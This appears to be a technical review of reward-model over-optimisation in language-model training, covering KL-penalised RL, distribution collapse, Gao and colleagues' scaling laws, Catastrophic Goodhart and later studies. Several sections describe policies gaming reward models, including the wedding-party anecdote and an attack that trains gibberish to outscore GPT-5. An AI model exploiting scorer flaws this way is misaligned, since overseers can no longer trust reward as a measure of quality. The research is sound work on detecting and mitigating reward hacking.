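In the human version of the task, labellers saw an excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. Their instructions were to consider the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood implied by the events, and never to choose explicit or offensive text. The team trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices and used it to train a policy. They then compared policies on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labellers voting on each. Labellers preferred the human-trained policy to the untrained model on 88% of excerpts, and to the policy trained on the review classifier on 77%. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made little difference.

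The samples suggest why the classifier did badly. The table gives one continuation from each model for three excerpts, some of them cut short.

| The story so far | Untrained | Trained on the classifier | Trained on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn has a story about Paul Gibson, a local politician | "He was running for the supreme court and his campaign was violent." | "I love that story. You should read it again." | "Paul is a very nice guy, a true gentleman" |
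| Pearl and two companions, afraid of some men, reach a police counter | "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" | "He looked up at the three with a friendly smile." | "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them" |
| Ailia rises to face Gunnar as calmly as possible | "I will not fight." | "I love this. I love this whole room." | "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." |

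"You should read it again" is something a reviewer would write. In a positive product review, the writer is pleased with the product, and direct praise is the clearest sign of that. In a novel, it is mostly the characters who are happy, and the author can show this through what they do. A classifier trained on reviews has had little chance to learn to distinguish a happy scene from a character who announces that she loves the room. The KL penalty doesn't help much here, because "I love this whole room" is good English. Some of the classifier-trained policy's continuations weren't cheerful at all. In another one set at the police station, a boy reports that a friend has been kidnapped.

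However, the 77% figure may partly reflect differences other than the move from reviews to fiction. The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2, so it had already learned a great deal about language, while the classifier was a separate six-layer network. A stronger classifier trained on the same reviews might have lost by less. The labellers also had instructions, such as the rule about explicit text, that Amazon ratings don't reflect. As in the summary tests, they came from the same pool that had supplied the training choices. The result does show that 5,000 judgements about the right kind of text worked better than a ready-made classifier for a related property of another kind of text.

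Seven of the nine random continuations printed for the human-trained policy mention a smile. The classifier-trained policy's nine include two smiles, and the untrained model's nine include none. Nine samples are too few to measure anything, but they suggest that human labels can also lead a policy to rely on one convenient sign of happiness.

### The best policy without a penalty

The six identical strings are close to what the mathematics predicts. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the average score of a policy π is

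J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. This is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the highest one, and it reaches the highest one only if all the probability is on outputs with that score. If a single output has the top score, the best policy writes it every time. If several outputs tie, any split among them is equally good, including always writing the same one.

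Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They treat it as separate from errors in the scorer and from a failure to try enough different outputs, although both can make it worse. Even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, the policy that maximized it would still write only the top-scoring text. Most people who ask for another story want a different one, but a scorer that rates each output separately cannot detect that the last thousand stories were the same.

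Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for ignoring variety in some tasks, since a person who wants a translation usually needs only one good one. But they argue that a full distribution over outputs also carries information about the model's uncertainty, which collapse destroys, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor. The second argument seems weaker to me, because a defender of rewards wants the highest-scoring output, not the most probable one.

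Losses of fluency and variety also appear in practice. Korbak and colleagues cite examples from many tasks, including translation (Choshen and colleagues), summarisation (Paulus and colleagues), stories, dialogue and code.

### The best policy with a penalty

With the KL penalty, the quantity to maximise becomes

J = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))]

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the score, then dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one:

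π\*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the formula for J makes ρ cancel, leaving

J = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So π\* is the only optimal policy.

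The ratio between any two outputs shows what the penalty does:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂) × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Each increase of β in an output's score multiplies its probability relative to other outputs by e, or about 2.7. A higher score therefore makes an output more common while leaving the others possible, but an output with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the collapsed policy.

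Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to test their training. They drew a large number of continuations from the reference model and weighted each by e^(r/β) to estimate the highest score that any policy could reach at a given distance from it. Policies trained on two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, scored significantly below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only at modest distances, because at larger ones the weights fall mainly on continuations so rare that even a large sample would probably miss them.

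### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule updates a belief on new evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence given that possibility, then rescaling. The formula for π\* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, e^(r/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior, or updated belief. Training with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, which means searching among distributions we can compute with for the one closest to a posterior.

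In their derivation, e^r has to be a probability, so r can never be positive. The log of a classifier's probability meets that condition. With r = log p and β = 1, the best policy is

π\*(y) = ρ(y) p(y) / Σ ρ(y′) p(y′)

which is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text has the property. Other values of β replace p with p^(1/β). At β = 0.5 that is p², as if two independent judges had both found the property in the text.

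The derivation requires rewards of zero or less, but log odds can be positive. Subtracting the highest score from every score fixes this without changing the optimum. The optimum is then formally a posterior, but the evidence is no longer the event that the classifier was trained to recognise.

The most useful part of this account, I think, is practical. It separates choosing a target distribution from getting the policy to match it, and

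 so separates two kinds of failure. Both occurred in the sentiment experiments. The gap that closed with longer training was a failure to reach the target. "You should read it again" was a fault in the target itself, and longer training would have made it worse.

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They attribute good results to minimising a divergence, because maximising reward without doing so leads to degenerate text, while minimising a divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. Their example of a method without reinforcement learning is generative distributional control, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction and gets comparable results. The argument supports including a reference model in the objective, but it is weaker as a case against reward maximisation, because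 the algebra above shows that maximising the penalised reward and minimising the divergence from π\* are the same task.

They also list limits to their account. It takes the scorer as given, although scorers have errors that a policy can exploit. It offers little help in choosing β and doesn't explain why, in a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Finally, the posterior may be a distribution that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce exactly.

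The Bayesian account explains how a penalised policy can keep some of the reference model's variety, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep much. A posterior can be very narrow if the evidence is strong enough, and its strength depends on how the developer turns the classifier's output into a reward.

### Probability, log probability or log odds

Suppose the reference model has only three continuations for some opening. The first is neutral, with a reference probability of 0.90 and a classifier probability of 0.5. The second is cheerful, with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.9. The third is gushing, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The formula for π\* gives the best policy under each reward.

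| Reward | β | Neutral | Cheerful | Gushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| p | 1 | 86% | 13% | 2% |
| log p | 1 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| log p | 0.5 | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Log odds | 2 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Log odds | 1 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Log odds | 0.5 | 1% | 7% | 92% |

The row for log p with β = 1 is ordinary conditioning, and counting gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 continuations, the reference model writes the neutral one 9,000 times, the cheerful one 900 times and the gushing one 100 times. If the classifier is calibrated, readers would label 4,500, 810 and 99 of these positive, which are 83%, 15% and 2% of the 5,409 positive labels. This reward suits a developer who wants the kind of positive text that the reference model would write anyway. But the classifier has to be calibrated on the texts it scores, and one trained on Amazon reviews may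 well be miscalibrated on novels.

With log odds and β = 1, the gushing continuation becomes the most common, although the reference model wrote it only once in a hundred times. Halving β raises its probability to 92%. Nearly all the variety is then lost, even though the penalty still applies and the policy is at its exact optimum.

The difference comes from how much each reward rises as the classifier becomes more confident. A classifier usually computes the log odds first and then converts them to a probability, p. A small increase in the log odds always raises a log-odds reward by the same amount, but it raises log p by only (1 − p) times that amount and p by p(1 − p) times that amount. At p = 0.999, both log p and p have almost stopped rising. At p = 0.001, log p still rises nearly as fast as the log odds, while p hardly changes. A policy that starts from very gloomy text therefore gets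 a strong signal from log p and a weak one from p.

The rewards also differ in range. Because p lies between 0 and 1, a reward of p with β = 1 can change the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by a factor of at most 2.7, so even text rated as certainly negative remains fairly common. A reward of log p has no lower limit, so the probability of such text falls to zero as p approaches zero. Log odds have no upper or lower limit.

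Log odds are risky when a classifier is overconfident because they have no upper limit. Suppose there is a fourth continuation that reads like a book review, and the reference model gives it a probability of only 0.0001 while the classifier gives it 0.9999. With log odds and β = 1, the best policy writes it 27% of the time. If the classifier gave it 0.99999, the policy would write it 79% of the time. With log p, the rate would be about 0.02% in both cases. Telling 0.9999 from 0.99999 by experiment requires distinguishing one error in ten thousand from one in a hundred thousand, and few test sets are big enough for that, so a log-odds reward makes the policy depend heavily on a difference that developers usually can't measure.

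If an ideal classifier learns from equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, then p/(1 − p) is how many times more common a text is among the positive reviews than the negative ones. When the reward is the log odds and β = 1, the best policy multiplies each text's reference probability by this ratio. It therefore favours text that hardly ever appears in negative reviews, even if that text is also rare in positive ones. This may suit a developer who wants unmistakably positive stories rather than typical positive ones.

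All three rewards rank any set of outputs in the same order. A labeller who always picked the higher-scoring continuation, like the simulated one in the mock experiment, would therefore make the same choices under each reward, and a reward model could not learn which scale to use from those choices alone. Without a KL penalty, the scale doesn't change the best policy either, because the same output scores highest under all three rewards, but it can still affect how training reaches that policy.

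Later work has used rewards with a ceiling, such as the log p reward that Roit and colleagues used for summaries. With their penalty weight α, the best policy is proportional to ρ × p^((1−α)/α), where ρ is the summary's probability under the reference model. The second factor is p⁹ at α = 0.1 and p⁴ at α = 0.2. At α = 0.1, the policy strongly disfavors doubtful summaries. If two summaries have the same ρ, one with p = 0.99 is about 470 times as common as one with p = 0.5. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only about 8%, whereas with a log odds reward and the same penalty it would multiply the probability by about a billion.

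Korbak and colleagues describe a blunter alternative, from 2021 work by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, for text that is either acceptable or not. The target distribution gives unacceptable text a probability of zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged. One can sample from it by drawing from the reference model until an output is acceptable. In the three-continuation example, a cut-off at p = 0.9 would leave the cheerful continuation with 90% and the gushing one with 10%, the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Text gains no extra probability by being more positive than the cut-off requires. The weakness is that a continuation at 0.89 is excluded completely, although it may be just as good as one at 0.90.

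A ceiling on the reward limits how much a policy gains from the classifier's most extreme scores, but it doesn't correct those scores. If a classifier gives book-review praise and a happy scene the same probability of 0.99, any reward based on p will be the same for both. Even with log p as the reward, the highest-scoring continuation becomes the most likely if β is small enough. In the example, the gushing continuation becomes more likely than the cheerful one once β falls below about 0.043. Experiments are needed to show whether a KL penalty prevents over-optimisation in practice.

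### The wedding parties

The best-known story about a sentiment reward comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022). Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, had heard it from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimised a GPT policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. The policy's continuations ended up describing a wedding party, whatever the opening. The plot usually led to the wedding in a reasonable way, but in at least one case the policy ended the story it was given, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

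The account is second-hand, and janus introduces it with "It was something like this". It includes no samples, scores or training settings, and it doesn't specify whether the reward model was trained on reviews or on human choices. Christiano told janus that the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The post opens with a correction because janus had wrongly believed that text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model discussed in much of the post, was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That mistake doesn't affect the anecdote, which concerns a different model.

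A comment under the post, apparently by Christiano, attributes the weddings to the reward, which was a weak predictor's estimate of the completion's sentiment. The predictor was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding would therefore be the highest-scoring ending however the story began. The comment contrasts this with a model trained to follow instructions, where the best output depends on the request, so different prompts lead to different habits.

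The explanation fits the formula for π\* well. Suppose a predictor gives a wedding a 0.999 probability of positive sentiment and a reunion or a recovery from illness 0.99. If the reward is the log odds and β = 0.1, the wedding would be favored by a factor of about ten billion, enough to outweigh almost any difference in how naturally each ending follows from the opening. If the reward is log p, with the same β, the factor would be 1.09, and most stories would keep their own endings. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the real scores. The stories were fluent, which suggests that something, perhaps a weak KL penalty or an early stop, still kept the policy near ordinary language. The mock experiment had no such restraint and produced strings of adverbs.

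On this view, starting a new story after a section break may simply be the most probable way to reach a wedding when the opening offers no short path to one. The post instead suggests a possible link to power-seeking, because a section break frees the policy from the constraints of the earlier text. It predicts that breaks would be more frequent after openings far from any wedding. That prediction follows from both accounts, so confirming it would not show which is right.

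Sameness of this kind can also be hard to detect. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023), a follow-up from Conjecture, compared how widely several OpenAI models spread their probability over the next token, and found no consistent narrowing in the one trained by reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the wedding-party policy might have passed the same test. It could have spread its probability over many words at each step, producing varied plots, and still have ended every story at a wedding. The commenter suggested comparing the meanings of whole texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The post's author had already tried this and given up, because the embeddings put similar completions far apart.

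## Simulated experiments with a known true score

Nobody published measurements of how the quality of the wedding stories changed during training. Such measurements are expensive because people have to judge outputs from many versions of a policy, and neighbouring versions differ so slightly that each comparison needs many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. They defined its score as the true quality of an output, so they could compute true quality at any point in training.

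### A reward model in place of people

The large model, called the gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score counted as preferred. The team made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using the preferences but not the scores.

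The team then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both scores. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one.

One example uses a scorer with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer best-of-n selected as n grew.

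| n | Selected answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model's score never falls as n grows, because best-of-n always picks the answer that scores highest on that model. The gold score jumps around on a single question, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve that rises, levels off and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising.

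### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula. Rank everything the starting model could write by score, and let u be the fraction of outputs that score below a given one. Best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by n × u^(n−1), because any of the n draws can be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

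KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-64, log 64 is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, so the divergence is 3.2 nats and d is 1.8. The divergence is 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 nats for best-of-60,000. The formula holds for any scorer that rarely gives ties, so the divergence does not measure how good the scorer is.

The team found the following curves by trying different formulas on their data. In both, α sets the initial gain and β sets the strength of the decline. The other rows follow from calculus. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning, and each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

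| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The gain disappears at twice the peak's distance with best-of-n and at e times that distance with reinforcement learning, which are four times and about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, but losing the whole gain would take 16 nats and about 24 million samples. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe in practice, because heavy optimisation takes so many samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

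The team chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and it can't be right near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted those results about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

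Divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. When the team plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Scorer size, data and the KL penalty

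With larger scorers, the true score peaked higher and declined less. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every scorer size, while β fell smoothly as the scorer grew. According to this fit, a larger scorer stays reliable for longer but doesn't speed up the early gains.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The team had expected a more capable policy to exploit the scorer sooner.

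The KL penalty raised the small model's score at any given divergence but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. Penalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against divergence and stopped earlier along it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they tried the penalty with only one size of policy and scorer. Still, the result suggests that the penalty protects quality mainly by limiting how far training goes, which a developer could also do by ending the run earlier.

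### The same pattern with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar decline two years earlier, with people as the judges. They trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually people liked the summaries less the higher the reward model rated them. One of these summarisers had a KL divergence of 250, about eighty times that of best-of-64.

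They also selected summaries by best-of-n, using either ROUGE or their reward models as the score. With ROUGE, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level. Over-optimisation therefore also happens with scorers that aren't learned, and in this comparison the learned ones could be optimised further before quality fell.

The human experiment matters because the gold model is an imperfect copy of human judgement. In the riddle example, it scores the pothole above the sponge, the right answer. When a policy exploits an error that the gold and small models share, the simulated experiment records an improvement. Such shared errors are likely when all the models derive from GPT-3, so the real decline could start earlier than the curves suggest. The simulated labels also had unusually little noise, because the preferred answer was always the one with the higher gold score.

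*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) removes some of these doubts. The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold model and trained small Qwen models as scorers. In some runs, added noise changed a third of the labels. More comparisons still raised the peak in much the same way.

Other experiments use tasks where the true score can be determined without a model. In one experiment from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded the hinted answer. The researchers optimised the model's written instructions instead of its parameters. Across this and two other tasks, the proxy score generally rose while the true score fell. The true score is beyond dispute, but the researchers planted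 the flaw in the proxy, so the result can't show how often ordinary scorers have one.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Part of the explanation is selection. Suppose that each answer's true quality and the scorer's error are independent, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum. The highest score among 64 answers will average about 3.3, but only half of that is quality. An answer can reach the top by being good or by being lucky, and the winner is usually some of each. The general rule for bell curves is

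expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The selected answer therefore has an expected quality of 1.66, compared with 2.34 for a perfect scorer. Its score overstates its expected quality by a factor of two, although the scorer is unbiased over all 64 answers. Still, 1.66 is an improvement. Under this rule, selecting for luck can make gains smaller than expected, but expected quality always rises with the score.

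For the true score to fall, the scorer has to get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the decline and that the β term captures it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the scorer's training data, it may learn that length is good, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data. Wang and colleagues explain more generally in their survey that strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where surface features that usually accompany quality come to dominate the score.

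Stiennon and colleagues measured a shift of this kind. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, chance level, for summaries from the model trained with human feedback. Their reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between the latter summaries, but it was biased towards longer ones. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

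### When a KL penalty cannot protect quality

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely, even though keeping the policy close to the starting model should help if scorers fail far from it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and ask how quickly extreme scores become rare among the starting model's outputs.

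A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero, as 1/x³ does. The bell curve is light-tailed, and so is a distribution where this chance is e^(−x).

Consider a policy that behaves like the starting model except that, with probability 10/t, it writes an output scoring above some high threshold t. Those outputs raise the average score by about 10 or more, whatever the threshold. With q for the starting model's own chance of scoring above t, the divergence is roughly

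KL ≈ (10/t) × log((10/t)/q)

If the threshold is 10,000, one output in a thousand is extreme. With the light tail, q is e^(−10,000) and the divergence is about 10 nats. With the heavy tail, q is one in a trillion and the divergence is only 0.02 nats, far less than for best-of-64. Raising the threshold to a million leaves the light-tailed divergence at 10 nats but reduces the heavy-tailed divergence to 0.0003 nats. At β = 0.1, the heavy-tailed penalty would then be 0.00003 for a gain of 10. If the extreme scores are due to error, true quality hardly changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before.

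Kwa and colleagues prove this for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, however large the gain and however small the divergence. By contrast, they also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The first of these theorems shows that bad policies exist close to the starting model, but training may not find them. A model with a limit on output length has finitely many outputs, so its scores have a maximum and can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution only over some range. A bounded reward prevents the problem, but it can misrepresent the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading system whose profits depend on a few very large gains.

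The team also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The team then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Including the best sequence in 1% of outputs would have incurred a penalty of 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Neither test suggests that a penalised policy could make large gains from rare, extreme outputs.

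Gao's curves turn down, which the reassuring theorem seems to rule out. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors depend on quality, which violates the theorem's assumption. In their example, a scorer with light-tailed errors is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors. However strict the selection, expected quality ends up no more than one standard deviation above average.

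### High scores for bad answers

Sampling ordinary text can miss extreme scores that a model trained to seek them will find. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. They used GRPO to train a language model to raise the reward model's score, but before scoring each output they replaced every token with another according to a fixed random mapping, which turned the text into gibberish. They tested the trained model on 100 prompts, with eight outputs for each.

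| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| Answers from GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Gibberish from the trained attacker | 43.8 |

All 800 pieces of gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random tokens scored low, so unfamiliar text alone isn't enough to get a high score; the attacker had to find particular patterns. The result also shows that a scorer can rank ordinary answers well and still misjudge other text. However, the attack used no KL penalty, and it included a scrambling step that isn't part of normal training. A reference model gives strings like these almost no probability, so even a moderate KL penalty would probably keep a policy from producing them.

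Fluent answers with hidden flaws are a more realistic danger, because a penalty barely discourages them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on 967 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. Many of the pairs came from law and compliance, where the flawed answer had nearly the same length and structure as the good one. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but each had weak spots. One chose correctly in only 21% of pairs where the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. Larger models weren't reliably better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

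The team could repair known weaknesses without retraining. A reward model of this type computes its score as a weighted sum of internal values, so they found the combinations of values that distinguished flawed answers from good ones and removed their influence on the score. Accuracy rose by 15 to 36 percentage points on the targeted flaws and changed by −2 to +4 points on the others. The method needs examples of each flaw, and a policy in training may find a flaw for which nobody has collected examples. The team tested only the scorers, not policies trained on them.

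A scorer can also give very different scores to answers that are all correct. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several equally good answers. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. On a set of prompts with several acceptable answers, the same model ranked good answers above bad ones 99% of the time, but gave equally good answers similar scores only 42% of the time.

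These differences affect training. Suppose a policy answers the Wimbledon question four times, twice with Djokovic and twice with Farah. All four answers are correct, but GRPO makes Djokovic more likely and Farah less likely. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages would be +1 and −1 even if the scores were −1.3 and −1.4. When a policy already answers well, it may have only these arbitrary preferences left to learn from. They can also reduce variety by favouring one correct answer over the rest.

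### Averaging several scorers

If errors differ between scorers, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. In the bell-curve example, averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the expected quality of the best of 64 answers from 1.66 to 2.10, close to the perfect scorer's 2.34. But scorers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, using four scorers would raise the expected quality only to 1.72.

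Viswanathan and colleagues tested a low-compute version of an ensemble, running one reward model four times with a random 2% of its units switched off each time and averaging the scores. This brought no overall benefit for any of four reward models and made one of them clearly worse. The result is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained scorers, because the four runs used nearly the same network. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on separately trained ensembles, which according to its title "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Averaging cannot remove an error that all the scorers share, such as a preference for long answers learned from the labellers.

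### New labels as the policy moves

A developer can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the scorer before it becomes unreliable. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages, with a fresh scorer for each. If α and β stay the same and the gains add up, the final gold score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

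The last term is the benefit of relabelling. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single run peaks at d = 7.4 with a gold score of 1.5. Four stages covering the same distance would add 2.0, for a total of 3.5. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it can't hold for large k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as the stages get shorter. Relabelling also doesn't reduce the losses in the α term, including those from selecting lucky errors. If labellers misjudge the outputs in the same way each time, as Ziegler's labellers may have done with copied summaries, the new labels will contain the same mistake.

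*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tried to get the benefit without the labels. Its reward model also receives internal values from the policy, and part of the reward model is updated at every training step. Compared with the same training under a fixed reward model, the method raised win rates by 5 to 8 points on a chat benchmark and by 6 points on Reddit summaries. But each new training pair consists of the answers that the reward model itself rated highest and lowest in a group. If it overrates an answer, the update trains it to do so with more confidence. The gains show that the reward model made better use of the information it already had, but without new human judgements it cannot detect that an answer it rates highly is bad.

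### Coarser scores

To handle equally good answers, Viswanathan and colleagues replace continuous scores with a few levels. They run the reward model four times with random units switched off to see how much each score varies. They then group answers whose scores are probably close enough to count as equal, and use each group's rank as the reward. This slows training by about 15%.

One test used a reward model built mainly from comparisons about following instructions, but 20% of the comparisons favored hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the model's raw scores improved at the task at first, then got worse as training continued. It answered a riddle with "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". A policy trained on the coarser scores settled on a casino, hedged less and kept its performance on the task.

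They also trained a Llama model using four existing reward models. The table shows the Llama model's average accuracy on a mathematics test over three runs, with a weak and a stronger KL penalty. It scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Coarse, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Coarse, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
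| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Coarse scores helped most where raw scores had done the most damage. With ArmoRM, coarse scores recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the model still ended up less accurate than when it started. With the better reward models, the differences were small, apart from the 33.4, an average that includes one failed run. Across 24 comparisons on three tests, the team counts ten clear improvements and no significant losses. The stronger penalty often helped as much as coarse scores, raising GRM's result from 39.5 to 48.5 without any grouping.

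Grouping sometimes merges answers that differ in quality. For GRM, it raised the share of equally good answers treated as equal from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of good answers ranked above bad ones from 97% to 83%. Grouping also can't correct a large scoring error, so gibberish with a score of 43.8 would still form the top group.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak in quality, but the training reward keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to find it. A developer needs a separate measure of quality, usually people judging samples from successive versions of the model, as Stiennon's labellers did. This takes far fewer judgements than training on human labels, but still enough to detect small differences between versions.

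Aouad and colleagues looked for a rule that would set the stopping point in advance. They model optimisation as picking the best from a set of bell-curve draws, where the expected gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A divergence of K nats allows about as much selection as choosing among e^K answers, while M comparisons contain information about only a limited number of answers. The best possible gain in true quality therefore grows roughly as

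√(min(log M, K))

To test how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, they trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the peak for each, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest scorer, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data support very slow growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. When the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

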